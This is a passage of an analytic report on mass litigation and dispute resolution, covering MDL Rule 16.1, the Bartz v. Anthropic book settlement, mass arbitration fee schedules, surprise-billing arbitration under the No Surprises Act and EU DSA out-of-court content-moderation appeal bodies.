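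Defense lawyers have high hopes for that topic. Thompson Hine advises companies to demand fact sheets that require proof of purchase, use and injury, as well as a *census*, or survey, of all the claims in the MDL. The firm cites the committee's notes on the rule, which allow judges to use "expedited methods" against claims that still lack support after the exchange. The notes also require the judge to consider whether the plaintiff had reasonable access to the information, which helps plaintiffs.

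Crowell & Moring's *FRCP 16.1 Now in Play for MDLs* (2025), from another defense firm, explains why sceptics expect little of Rule 16.1. The rule uses "should" throughout rather than "must", so it doesn't bind the judge. The lawyers have to give their views on exchanging evidence, but the judge need not order any exchange, and a defendant has no real way to appeal if the judge ignores the rule.

There is little evidence yet that orders under the rule have changed anything. Thompson Hine's guide uses figures from June 2026, six months after the rule took effect, but names no order made under it. Its examples of early rulings that ended large groups of claims, in the litigation over Zantac and the weedkiller paraquat, both came before the rule. Judges had been using fact sheets and censuses for years, so even a strict order in 2026 might have been issued without the rule. Crowell & Moring expected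 it would be several years before anyone could judge the rule's effect.

The rule will matter more if AI makes it cheaper to recruit clients and draft complaints, because requiring evidence that a chatbot can't write, such as old pharmacy records, should still work.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Authors have used the other form of grouping, the class action, against AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use but building a library from pirate sites was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made the deal binding on July 20, 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

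The settlement covers only a list of 482,460 works, each with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely US copyright registration. Using a list saved the court from deciding millions of individual questions about eligibility, but it left out most of the pirated copies. Italian publishers and writers with unregistered books asked to join, and the judge refused, reasoning that they had lost nothing because they could still sue on their own. They do keep that legal right, but someone with one unregistered novel can't claim statutory damages and is unlikely to find a lawyer to take the case.

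Owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April, and Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) gives a final count of 449,731 works, or 93%. The owners of only 1,802 works opted out. The settlement is worth about $3,000 a work before fees and costs, with a first payment of about $2,204.

Here grouping made each claim cheap to handle. The court expected the administrator, JND Legal Administration, to cost about $15 million, or $33 per claimed work. The lawyers for the class reported 34,382 hours, including some projected hours, which is less than five minutes per work. They asked for $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them $101.6 million, about 7% of the fund.

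The authors and publishers still had to divide the money. By default, the author and publisher of a trade book each get half, while an author whose rights have reverted gets everything. When JND sent out the proposed shares in September, many authors found that publishers had claimed all the money for books in print, or half or more for books the publishers no longer controlled. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a guide from a blog that warns authors about bad deals, lists dozens of publishers that did this. Several called the claims a mistake, and the head of one, Kensington, blamed a misunderstanding of how to fill in the bulk claim form. The Authors Guild reported that publishers were correcting the errors.

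Corrections were slow because staff had to review each one by hand. Authors logged back in, saw the same mistakes and resubmitted their changes. JND doubled the time for disputes to 60 days. Some authors also found that a stranger had claimed their books, and Writer Beware describes one claimant as an apparent scammer. A fund that accepts online forms is an obvious target for AI-written claims, though nobody has shown that AI produced these claims.

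Claimants who disagree first negotiate, with JND passing notes and contracts between them (Textbook and Academic Authors Association [TAA], 2026). If that fails, the special master, Theodore Cheng, decides, and nobody can appeal. Having no appeal is reasonable for a dispute over half of $3,000, but harder to accept for an author with 16 disputed books, or when one ruling on a publisher's standard contract would affect hundreds of people. Cheng's rulings will rest on confidential papers, so other authors may not learn from them.

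Disputes over some works don't delay payment for the others. In late November the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the first payments as expected the week of November 23, covering about 70% of the award for each undisputed work. Claimants will receive the rest of the award after Anthropic makes its last payment of $450 million, which is due by September 25, 2027, or earlier if the company has a "qualifying funding event". PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) notes that class members kept asking how to use the portal and how the split worked. A settlement may keep its cost per work low partly by leaving tasks to the claimants.

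*Bartz* is also less relevant to AI content than it seems, because the class members gave up claims about Anthropic's copying of their books but kept any claims about what Claude produces. A novelist whose plot appears in a chatbot's answer would have to bring a new case, and someone would have to compare the two texts.

Some authors prefer to stay out of class actions. ClaimsHero, a company that recruits claimants, has helped bring four group suits against Meta with more than 200 authors, according to Writer Beware. The company and its lawyers take 35% of any recovery plus expenses, compared with the 7% in *Bartz*, but these authors hope for much more than $3,000 a book. Where a contract bars class actions, lawyers file many arbitration demands together.

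### When nobody knows who made the image

Grouping saves money on the work that claims share. If *F* is the cost of the shared work, *v* the cost of the separate work on each claim and *n* the number of claims, then:

average cost per claim = *F* / *n* + *v*

In a hypothetical product case, proving the defect costs $20 million and checking each person's records costs $500. With 50,000 claimants, the average is $900 each, and nobody could afford to sue alone. Now suppose 50,000 women appear in deepfake nudes, each made by a different unknown person. The shared legal research might cost $50,000, but finding each maker through subpoenas to platforms and internet providers and then suing him might cost $6,000. The average is $6,001, so grouping the claims saves almost nothing.

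Around 2010, copyright owners in the US sued thousands of anonymous downloaders together so they could pay one filing fee and send one batch of subpoenas. In *AF Holdings v. Does 1–1058* (2014), a federal appeals court held that people who had shared the same file at different times did not belong in one case. The deepfake makers have even less in common, since they made different pictures of different women. The judicial panel is also unlikely to help. A review of its 2025 decisions by the defense firm Dechert found the panel hesitant to group cases when it couldn't sufficiently limit the range of defendants and claims.

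Claims are easier to group if the victims can sue a company that all the makers of the content used. Uber faces a multidistrict litigation (MDL) over sexual assaults on passengers, with 3,571 cases pending in June 2026. Each case involves its own driver and events, but the plaintiffs share questions about how Uber screened drivers and what it knew. Families are suing the game platform Roblox over child sexual exploitation in a similar MDL, with 162 cases.

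The women suing xAI over Grok's images are in a similar position, because one company made the model, ran it and posted the results. A court could decide once whether the company had adequate safeguards, and a grid could then set payments by how explicit an image was and how far it spread. Victims of images made with free software on someone's own computer have no single company to sue for all of this. They could sue the sites that host the pictures, but US law largely shields websites from liability for what users post.

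Defamation by chatbots falls somewhere in between. People defamed by the same chatbot could sue the same company, and one court could settle whether a warning about errors protects it. Each plaintiff would still have to prove the falsehood and the loss separately, and the few US suits so far are against several companies and not worth grouping. Copyright cases have already been grouped. The OpenAI cases before Judge Stein are an MDL, with 18 pending in June 2026.

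## Arbitration under mass filing

Courts can group similar claims only if those claims reach them. *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500* reports that nearly 80% of Fortune 500 companies make at least some of their customers or workers take disputes to private arbitration instead. Of the clauses that require this, 77% expressly bar class actions. Each person then has to file alone, and when thousands do so at the same time, someone has to pay for each case.

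### How bans on class actions led to mass arbitration

Vincent and Liza Concepcion wanted to bring a class action over about $30 in sales tax that AT&T had charged them on a phone it advertised as free. Their contract banned class actions and required individual arbitration, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce such terms. Hardly anyone arbitrates over $30, so most small claims were no longer brought at all. The main arbitration providers made companies pay most of the fees, but this cost companies little while few people filed.

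Around 2018, law firms began recruiting clients online and filing thousands of individual demands against one company at once. The early cases concerned wages, and later ones relied on privacy laws that give each person a fixed sum without proof of loss, according to National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025), by a firm that defends companies. Outside investors helped the firms pay their clients' share of the fees, according to the legal directory Legal 500. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had defended class-action bans on the ground that people could still bring many individual arbitrations, but it called the practice extortionate after people began doing so.

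The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers many of these cases, defines *mass arbitration* as at least 25 similar consumer or employment demands filed against the same company by lawyers who coordinate.

### The fees for 1,000 demands

The American Arbitration Association changed its fees in January 2024. The table shows the fees for 1,000 consumer demands under its *Consumer Fee Schedule* (2023) and its *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026), which keeps the 2024 arbitration fees. The table assumes that arbitrators decide every case on written documents and spend five hours on each.

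| What the company owes | 2023 schedule | Since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When the demands arrive | $287,500 | $8,125 |
| When the cases go ahead individually | | $279,375 |
| Before the AAA appoints arbitrators | $1,400,000 | $450,000 |
| When the documents are due | | $600,000 |
| Arbitrators' pay | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Total | $3,187,500 | $2,837,500 |

In 2023 the company had to pay almost $1.7 million before any arbitrator had read a claim. *The Evolution of Mass Arbitration*, by Harris, Masha and Swinton, puts the figure at $1.775 million or more, but it uses the AAA's single-case prices, and the AAA was already discounting bulk filings.

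If each of the 1,000 people has a 5% chance of winning $2,500, their claims are together worth $125,000. Under the 2023 schedule, the company would expect to spend about $3.3 million on fees and awards to have them all decided. Settling for $1,000 each would save it about $2.3 million and give the claimants eight times what their claims were worth. The pressure to settle is the same whether the claims are good or bad. That pressure also gave people like the Concepcions some leverage for the first time since 2011.

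The 2024 schedule spreads the fees over time more than it reduces them. The total falls by only 11%, and that saving depends on quick decisions. Arbitrators used to get a flat $1,500 for a documents-only case and now get $300 an hour, so the new schedule costs the company more once a case takes more than about six hours. Cole, Melcher and colleagues, in *AAA Issues Updates to Consumer Mass Arbitration Rules and Fee Schedule*, expected the cost per case to rise. If all 1,000 cases reach an arbitrator and nobody qualifies for a waiver, the claimants' side pays $150,000 instead of $100,000.

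### The process arbitrator

The delay in payment gives the company time to challenge weak demands before it pays for them. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration Supplementary Rules* (2024), the AAA can appoint a *process arbitrator* once both sides have paid the flat opening fee. This arbitrator decides whether the claimants met the filing requirements and took any steps the contract requires first, which demands belong in the group, and whether some should go to small claims court. The ruling is due within 30 days of the last submission and binds the arbitrators who later decide the individual cases, unless one of them finds an abuse of discretion.

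If the process arbitrator removed 400 of the 1,000 demands, the company would owe $187,500 to proceed with the other 600. Under the old schedule, it would already have paid $287,500, with no refund if the cases settled or the claimants withdrew.

The claimants' lawyers must also affirm that the information in each demand is true to the best of their knowledge. Companies had complained about claimants who did not exist, had filed twice or had never agreed to arbitrate. An affirmation requires lawyers to do some checking and gives the arbitrator a reason to punish dishonest ones, but it does not stop real customers from filing hopeless claims.

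American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* gives the figures for 2025:

| | Consumer | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Mass arbitrations filed | 81 | 7 |
| Individual demands filed | 104,556 | 269 |
| Cases going on to individual arbitration, including older filings | 3,665 | 33,008 |
| Cases closed at that stage | 6,360 | 1,393 |
| Share of those that settled | 72% | 70% |
| Share that ended in an award | under 1% | about 7% |

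Almost all of the 33,008 employment cases came from one very large filing in 2024. The number of mass arbitrations barely changed, from 92 in 2024 to 88, but the number of demands fell from about 280,000 to just under 105,000. The new rules were already in force when the 280,000 demands arrived, so they don't easily explain the drop. The AAA says that one large filing can substantially change a year's figures, and that companies may be settling before anyone files or dealing with claims elsewhere.

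Among consumer cases that settled, 96% did so before the American Arbitration Association (AAA) had appointed an arbitrator. Two lawyers at Skadden, a firm that defends companies, see the lack of decisions as proof that fees rather than the merits drive the settlements (McTigue and Slawe, in *The AAA's Infographic and the Continued Abuse of Mass Arbitration*). The AAA's *2024 Mass Arbitration Infographic* (2025) gives their argument some support. It lists 73 consumer awards, about 1% of the cases closed that year, while about 14% of ordinary consumer arbitrations at the AAA end in an award. But these awards don't suggest that the claims are worthless. They total $364,699 and average $10,131, which implies that 36 of the 73 claimants won money, though the 73 cases may well be the strongest ones.

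### How companies avoid the fees

Companies have also rewritten their contracts. Frankel's *Fighting Mass Arbitration*, a study of 106 large consumer companies, found that most now require claimants to take other steps before filing. Many contracts also require claims to proceed in batches. If a contract allowed 50 cases at a time and each batch took six months, the last of 1,000 claimants would wait ten years. Some courts have upheld such clauses, partly because they pause filing deadlines, but a California federal judge objected to one that offered no relief from unreasonable delay.

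Arbitration providers can also combine cases. When a law firm brought thousands of identical video-privacy claims against an entertainment company, the fees could have exceeded $12 million. JAMS, the AAA's main competitor, consolidated the claims into one arbitration, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to order separate arbitrations.

A company can also refuse to pay its arbitration fees. Former Twitter employees had won a court order making the company, now X Corp., pay more than $10 million in fees. In September 2025 the Second Circuit reversed that order in *Frazier v. X Corp.*, holding that arbitrators should decide fee disputes and that a court could not use the federal arbitration statute to force payment. When a company doesn't pay, the provider usually closes the case. In a later article (abstract in Public Citizen's *Richard Frankel article on mass arbitration*), Frankel argues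 that this lets the company choose the forum, because it can hold people to arbitration when they file singly and leave when they file together. The AAA can refuse to handle that company's future consumer cases, but this may not deter a company that wants to leave arbitration.

Mass arbitration could spread to AI content where the claimants are an AI company's users. They have usually accepted its terms, and some of their claims will be alike. People who appear in deepfakes without having signed up are in a different position, as Al-Khatahtbeh argues in her suit against xAI.

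### One offer from each side

The US government wrote the rules for arbitrating medical bills, and parties have kept filing disputes. Doctors who had no contract with a patient's insurer, for example in an emergency room, used to bill the patient for whatever the insurer didn't cover. The No Surprises Act has largely stopped this since January 2022, and the doctor and the insurer must now settle the price between themselves.

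The two sides have 30 business days to negotiate. After that, either can start *independent dispute resolution* (IDR), in which a government-certified private company acts as arbitrator. Each side submits one offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. The law also requires arbitrators to consider the *qualifying payment amount*, a benchmark that is roughly the median price the insurer pays doctors under contract for the same service in the same area.

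In theory this rule makes both sides reasonable, because an extreme offer loses. Let *v* be what the arbitrator thinks the service is worth and *o* the insurer's offer. If the arbitrator picks the closer offer, the doctor wins with any offer below

2*v* − *o*

If the arbitrator values a service at $450 and the insurer offers $200, the doctor can win with an offer of up to $700. If the insurer offers $400, the doctor can win with at most $500. An insurer that always offers a low benchmark therefore loses often and pays more when it loses.

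### A forecast of 17,000 disputes

Federal officials expected about 17,000 disputes a year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the process, gives the actual numbers in CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026):

| Year | Disputes filed |
|---|---|
| 2022 (from April 15) | 200,184 |
| 2023 | 679,317 |
| 2024 | 1,463,868 |
| 2025 | 2,559,375 |

The number of disputes in 2025 was 150 times the forecast. Becker's *No Surprises dispute volume grows 77% in one year* (2026), which summarizes Georgetown University research, reports another 1.75 million disputes in the first half of 2026.

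The arbitrators have handled this volume much better than a court could have. In the second half of 2025 they closed 1,449,900 disputes and received 1,372,563, according to CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*. They made 62% of their payment decisions within 30 business days, up from 37% in the first half of the year. By December they had resolved 92% of all disputes ever filed. CMS certified two more arbitration companies in June 2025, bringing the total to 15, and by September 2026 there were 17 (LaPointe, 2026, *HHS adds new IDR entity as surprise billing disputes surge*). CMS also automated some of its checks on new filings.

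They will need to keep growing. At their late-2025 pace, they would have closed about 300,000 fewer disputes than arrived in the first half of 2026.

### Disputes that should not be there

Insurers challenged the eligibility of 42% of the disputes filed in the second half of 2025, and arbitrators found 19% ineligible. A dispute may be ineligible because it belongs under a state's own system, for example, or because the doctor filed too soon. After a ruling, the party that started the dispute must wait 90 days before filing against the same opponent over a similar service.

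Congress intended the 90-day period to make the two sides settle similar bills using one ruling. CMS says it is unclear whether this has prevented any disputes. The rule has led insurers to object to 11% of disputes, claiming that the 90 days have not passed. One insurers' association says doctors take new disputes to different arbitration companies to hide the earlier ruling.

Checking eligibility is the main cause of delay, and the arbitrators who do it have a financial stake in the result. They receive a flat fee for each dispute they decide and nothing for one they reject as ineligible. In *New data, same problem*, an analysis for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Mansell and Gallamore (2026) put arbitrators' total pay at more than $1.2 billion in 2025. That is about $540 for each of the year's 2.2 million payment decisions. An arbitration company that correctly rejected 2,000 disputes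 would give up more than $1 million in fees.

That gives arbitrators a motive but doesn't prove that they act on it. The share of disputes they found ineligible has fallen from 69% in early 2022. CMS gives likely reasons, including better forms and more experienced filers, but the share would also fall if arbitrators had become less strict. Only an independent check of a random sample of their decisions could distinguish between these explanations.

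*The No Surprises Act IDR Process*, by Hoadley, Watts and colleagues, describes a lawsuit in which Anthem's Virginia insurer alleges that SCP Health, a company that staffs emergency rooms, filed 954 disputes against it in one day, 943 of them ineligible. The insurer says it still lost 329 of the 954 and had to pay an extra $340,000 for the care and $182,000 in fees. Federal judges have dismissed similar suits in California, Texas and Georgia because the No Surprises Act makes independent dispute resolution (IDR) awards final, though insurers are appealing. The judges may be reading the law correctly, but under their reading an arbitrator's decision to accept an ineligible dispute usually can't be overturned.

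### Who files and who wins

Ten filers accounted for 66% of the disputes in the second half of 2025. The largest was HaloMD, a Texas company that handles disputes for doctors. It filed about 1% of the disputed items in 2023 and 19% of the disputes in 2025. Several others are staffing companies with private equity owners.

These organized filers and the high awards they win explain the surge better than AI does. Federal data show who filed each dispute but not how they prepared it, so HaloMD and the other filers may well use AI. But the portal opened seven months before ChatGPT launched, and by the end of 2022 it had already received nearly 12 times the annual forecast. A billing company can file thousands of nearly identical disputes with ordinary software and a list of unpaid bills.

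Doctors and hospitals start 99.9% of the disputes and won about 85% of the payment decisions in late 2025. About 17% of the decisions were defaults. Doctors and hospitals won 90% of those and 84% of the decisions in which both sides took part, so defaults explain little of their success.

Award sizes vary widely by type of care. In the last quarter of 2025, the median award was about three times the benchmark for emergency care, almost 13 times for surgery, and more than 19 times for neurology and neuromuscular procedures (HFMA's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often*). Mansell and Gallamore cite a Texas surgeon with an insurer contract who received $1,843 for removing a prostate, while an assistant without a contract received $50,456 for the same type of operation.

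The choice of arbitrator also seems to matter. Georgetown found that one arbitration company ruled for providers in 99.4% of disputes, with a median award of six times the benchmark. Another ruled for them in 54.5%, with a median of 1.6 times the benchmark. The party that starts a dispute proposes the arbitrator, and the government assigns one only if the other side objects in time and the two can't agree. The companies most favorable to providers also handled the most cases. Differences in the kinds of bills they handle may explain some of the gap, but only a very uneven mix would explain all of it.

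Estimates of what this arbitration costs depend on the baseline used for comparison. The Georgetown researchers put the total for 2022 to 2025 at $22.4 billion, made up of about $15.6 billion from awards above the benchmark, $4.2 billion in the two sides' own handling costs, and the rest in fees. *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations* (Atta, 2026) reports an Employee Benefit Research Institute estimate that arbitration added $8.39 billion to what employers' health plans owed for 2025. Where the data allowed, the institute compared awards with what the plans had first paid. The effect on premiums is unclear, though New York blamed arbitration for much of a nearly 10% premium rise in its plan for state employees.

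### The providers' and arbitrators' defense

Doctors say that insurers bring this on themselves by paying too little at the start. When Judge Thomas Thrash dismissed the Georgia suit against HaloMD, he found it much more plausible that the insurer routinely made "lowball offers" than that doctors and arbitrators had conspired against it. Insurers usually offer the benchmark, while a typical winning offer is about 4.5 times that. If arbitrators choose the offer closer to their own valuation, they must typically value the service at 2.7 times the benchmark or more. An insurer that keeps offering the benchmark after losing 85% of the time is either making a mistake or hoping that Congress will change the law.

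Doctors also dispute the benchmark. In a case before the Fifth Circuit, the Texas Medical Association objects to "ghost rates", which are contract prices for services the contracting doctors never provide. Doctors have little reason to bargain hard over prices they will never charge, so including these rates can pull the median down.

The arbitration companies have formed a group to defend the system. The group argues that high awards reflect the bargaining power that doctors without contracts already had, since emergency patients can't shop around. HaloMD says the law has saved at least $1 billion on emergency care, but independent experts doubted the company's method, according to Parduhn (2026), in *HaloMD says No Surprises is lowering spending on emergency care*.

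A Brookings analysis of 2024 awards, which Mansell and Gallamore cite, supports this defense for emergency care, which makes up about half of all payment decisions. The average emergency award was close to what insurers had paid doctors without contracts before the law. The Georgetown total treats everything above the benchmark as a new cost, so it probably overstates what arbitration has added in emergency care. The average award was 2 to 2.4 times the old level for imaging and 1.7 times for the intensive care of newborns and children. The defense doesn't work for imaging, and awards of 13 or 19 times the benchmark would need a much better explanation than patients' inability to shop around.

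State systems also suggest that arbitration results depend on how the process is designed. Providers won about 60% of arbitrations in Washington, 66% in New Jersey and 81% in New York. In Virginia, they won 45% of 252 state cases in a year when the federal process received more than 34,000 disputes from the state. This comparison comes from Anthem's complaint against SCP Health, which attributes the difference to Virginia's tighter rules and official guidance. State cases may differ from federal ones, so these figures are only suggestive.

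### Cutting the fee from $115 to $15

In May 2026 the Trump administration issued a final rule that requires insurers to use standard codes on their payments, so that doctors can tell which bills qualify. The rule also shortens the 90-day wait for disputes filed in batches and cuts the administrative fee that each side pays per dispute from $115 to $15. CMS has to match the fee to the cost of running the process, and with millions of disputes the cost of each one is low. The fee therefore falls as filings rise, whereas a fee meant to screen claims should rise.

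Critics say a lower fee will bring in more disputes, and HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, says it could make small bills worth pursuing. How small can be estimated by applying the usual filing rule, that a claim must be worth more than it costs to bring. The loser pays the arbitrator, so a provider with an 85% chance of winning expects to pay 15% of about $540, or $81, plus the administrative fee. Ignoring staff costs, it needs to gain at least this much from a win:

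| Administrative fee | Extra payment needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $115 | $231 |
| $15 | $113 |

At the typical award of about 4.5 times the benchmark, the cut makes it worth disputing services with a benchmark between roughly $33 and $67. Most disputes already concern more expensive services. The cut could therefore bring in many very small bills, but it gives filers little new reason to dispute the costly ones. It would also help a small practice that an insurer had underpaid by $150. Most of the record filings in the first half of 2026 came before the rule appeared on June 4, so they are not evidence of its effect.

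### Paying private companies to decide

IDR shows that a government can get many disputes decided quickly if arbitrators are paid by the case. Arbitration companies hired staff and closed 2.8 million disputes in 2025, while the federal courts waited for Congress to create judgeships. The disputes didn't need a courtroom, and the losing side paid most of the cost.

An arbitration company earns more if it accepts doubtful disputes and if filers keep choosing it, which gives it a reason to favor filers. Since 2022, the filers have nearly always been doctors and hospitals. In consumer arbitration, the incentive instead favors the company that writes the contract, because that company picks the provider and can switch to a cheaper one, as some did after mass filings. Consumers in Arizona have accused the AAA of monopolizing the consumer arbitration market, and in November 2026 it asked the court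 to dismiss their suit, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*.

Some fixes would keep the extra capacity. The government could pay arbitrators the same whether they reject a dispute as ineligible or accept it after review, and could assign arbitrators at random. Mansell and Gallamore want CMS to screen disputes before they reach an arbitrator, but they would prefer Congress to abolish the process and set payment at the benchmark. That would end the disputes over price and most of the fees, but doctors would then have a strong incentive to dispute how insurers calculate the benchmark.

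Critics could see the problem in IDR because CMS publishes every payment decision next to a benchmark and, starting with the data for late 2025, also names the arbitrator. A dispute over a deepfake or a chatbot's false accusation has no benchmark price. If private companies decided a million such disputes a year and began to favor whoever brought them business, win rates would probably be the only figures that showed it, and only if someone published them.

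## Platform complaints and outside appeal bodies

In the EU, private bodies already decide disputes over online content, and some publish how often each side wins. The platforms lose most of the published cases. But in a majority of those cases the body never saw the post or account it was ruling on, because the platform didn't send it.

### From a platform's decision to a court

A dispute starts when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or refuses to act on a report. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platform to tell the user what it decided and how to challenge it. If it restricted a post or an account, it must also name the rule it applied. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than EU or national law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation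 decisions* (2026).

The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Software may help decide the complaint, but Article 20 doesn't allow it to decide alone. A parliamentary question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asks how the Commission enforces that ban. The newspaper report *Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert* (Walsroder Zeitung) says that people who lose an account often hear only from an AI bot.

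Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any certified ODS body that covers the platform, the language and the type of rule, even without complaining to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide. It can't impose a settlement, but both sides must engage with it in good faith, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The user can also go to court at any point, and a court's order binds the platform.

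Users have to find an appeal body that covers both their platform and their type of dispute. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that has received more than 30,000 disputes, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, but doesn't take disputes about impersonation, copyright or illegal content. User Rights, in Berlin, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and Pinterest. Neither covers X, so a woman in Paris who found a deepfake of herself there couldn't use them. She might try Platform Control, another German body, which planned to cover all the very large platforms from May 2026. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in Ireland in September, accepts complaints about illegal deepfakes on platforms run by companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok.

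She could also complain to a regulator, but it would not decide her case. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which enforces the DSA in Germany, received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 and passed most of them to its Irish counterpart, because the largest platforms have their EU offices in Ireland.

### 165 million complaints

The Commission's figures show how few disputes leave the platforms.

| Stage | Number | What it covers |
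|---|---|---|
| Decisions that users contested with the platform | 165 million | From the start of the DSA to February 2026 |
| Decisions that the platform then reversed | Almost 50 million (30%) | The same |
| Disputes that ODS bodies reviewed | Over 1,800 | January to June 2025; Facebook, Instagram and TikTok only |
| Closed ODS disputes that went against the platform | 52% | The same |

Platforms make between 17 million and more than 40 million moderation decisions a day in the EU. At that pace, users contested about 1% of them. If complaints arrived evenly over the two years, platforms rejected about 29 million in a typical six months. Out-of-court dispute settlement (ODS) bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes, or roughly one for every 16,000 rejected complaints. The true rate is higher because those 1,800 cases come from only three services, but platforms still resolve nearly all disputes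 through their internal complaint systems.

A rule against purely automated decisions may be easier to follow at this volume than it looks. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 165 million complaints, the work would take 5.5 million hours, or about 1,600 full-time reviewers for two years across all platforms in the EU. Two minutes is enough to review a nude image, but not to decide whether a joke in Slovak is hate speech.

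The ODS bodies report much larger numbers than the Commission. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. That total includes about 11,600 that the body could not take because they were outside its scope or the user had sent too little information. It also covers a later and busier period. The body received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers its first ten months, gives just over 1,500 decisions, much closer to the Commission's figure.

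Part of the growth came from people learning that the bodies exist. Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that it received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024 and 128 on the day in May 2026 when it published its second report. Platforms are supposed to tell users about ODS bodies, but the bodies complain that platforms do this badly.

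HateAid (2025), a German nonprofit that supports victims of online abuse, had its staff test the process as users by reporting 301 criminal posts on five platforms, filing 134 internal complaints and taking 50 cases to four ODS bodies. It found that incomplete replies, missing reference numbers and, in places, the lack of any complaint procedure made it almost impossible to follow up on a decision. Users who can't show what a platform decided will struggle to challenge the decision elsewhere.

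### Ruling without the post

After accepting a dispute, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the material. If the post is still online, it may use the link the user supplied. Otherwise, if the platform doesn't provide the material within 30 days, it can issue a default decision in the user's favor. In the year to March 2026, 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions (72%) were defaults.

| Type of dispute | Decisions | Decided on the material | Platform overturned in those |
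|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | About 5,200 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| All decisions | 10,285 | 2,907 | 59% |

The first figure in the table is the total minus the other types. About 97% of people who challenged a suspension therefore got a decision that was not based on the facts. Many of them had lost photographs, contacts or a source of income, and the body says frustrated users write to it every week.

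Suspensions are worse than other disputes partly because platforms put many of them in a separate legal category. The DSA lets users challenge decisions about "information provided by the recipients", meaning what users post. Platforms often reply that they suspended an account for the user's behavior, which would put the case outside Article 21. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a joint paper by the ODS bodies, says that this argument has excluded thousands of cases. It reprints refusal letters that do not name the post, the exact policy or the evidence. One letter, apparently from Meta, cites policies on "account integrity and authenticity", though the company has no single policy by that name.

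The platforms have a point about some accounts. A person who runs fifty accounts to inflate a video's view count, or who tries to steal passwords, may never have posted anything against the rules, and the ODS bodies agree that they can't review such cases. But a user suspended after several strikes for hate speech was suspended for what they posted. Only the platform's records show which kind of case it is, so an outside body that gets a form letter must either accept the company's explanation or disregard it. The bodies say they will disregard it and go ahead with the review.

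Privacy is the other objection. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025), a YouTube spokesperson said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards the company needed to share users' data. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube began sending material, so the privacy problem was solvable. YouTube still says that comments are outside the DSA's scope.

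Default decisions also help the bodies keep up. They take about 65 days on average, well within the limit, but no one has to read or watch anything to issue a default. If the platforms had sent the material in every case, Appeals Centre Europe would have had to review three and a half times as many files. Its throughput therefore comes partly from the platforms' failure to send material, which it complains about in its reports.

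### Why reversal rates mislead

Platforms lost 88% of cases at Appeals Centre Europe if defaults count as losses, and 59% of the cases it reviewed. But the reviewed cases are mostly about content left online, where platforms lose most often, and include very few suspensions, where they lose least often. If the defaults had gone the same way as reviewed cases of the same type, platforms would have lost about 47% of all disputes.

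User Rights has a similar gap. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of those because the dispute fell outside Article 21. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded and in 72.1% of cases with a substantive legal review. Where a platform had restricted content and was supposed to send it, 66% of decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those were in the user's favor.

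Even a rate based only on reviewed cases doesn't measure how often platforms get things wrong, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Let *e* be the share of a platform's decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people dispute and *b* the share of right ones that they dispute. If the ODS body always rules correctly, then:

reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

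A platform that makes more mistakes than another can still have a lower reversal rate, because the rate also depends on how often people dispute correct decisions. Suppose two platforms each make a million decisions, and an appeal body always rules correctly on the disputes it hears. The first platform gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and people dispute one in 100 of the wrong decisions and one in 10,000 of the right ones. The body hears 199 cases and reverses 100, or 50%. The second platform gets 2% wrong, and people dispute its wrong decisions at the same rate, but they dispute one in 1,000 of its right ones. The body hears 1,180 cases and reverses 200, or 17%.

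Organizations that file in bulk push the rate in the other direction. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed about posts platforms had left up, and won 68% of them. The groups pick posts they believe break the rules, partly to show regulators a pattern. Another group sent in hundreds of racist comments about players after a Champions League match, and the body ruled against Meta in all 20 it had reviewed by the time of its report. These results are good evidence that platforms leave up plainly racist posts in Slovak and Polish, but they can't show what share of all posts left online should have come down.

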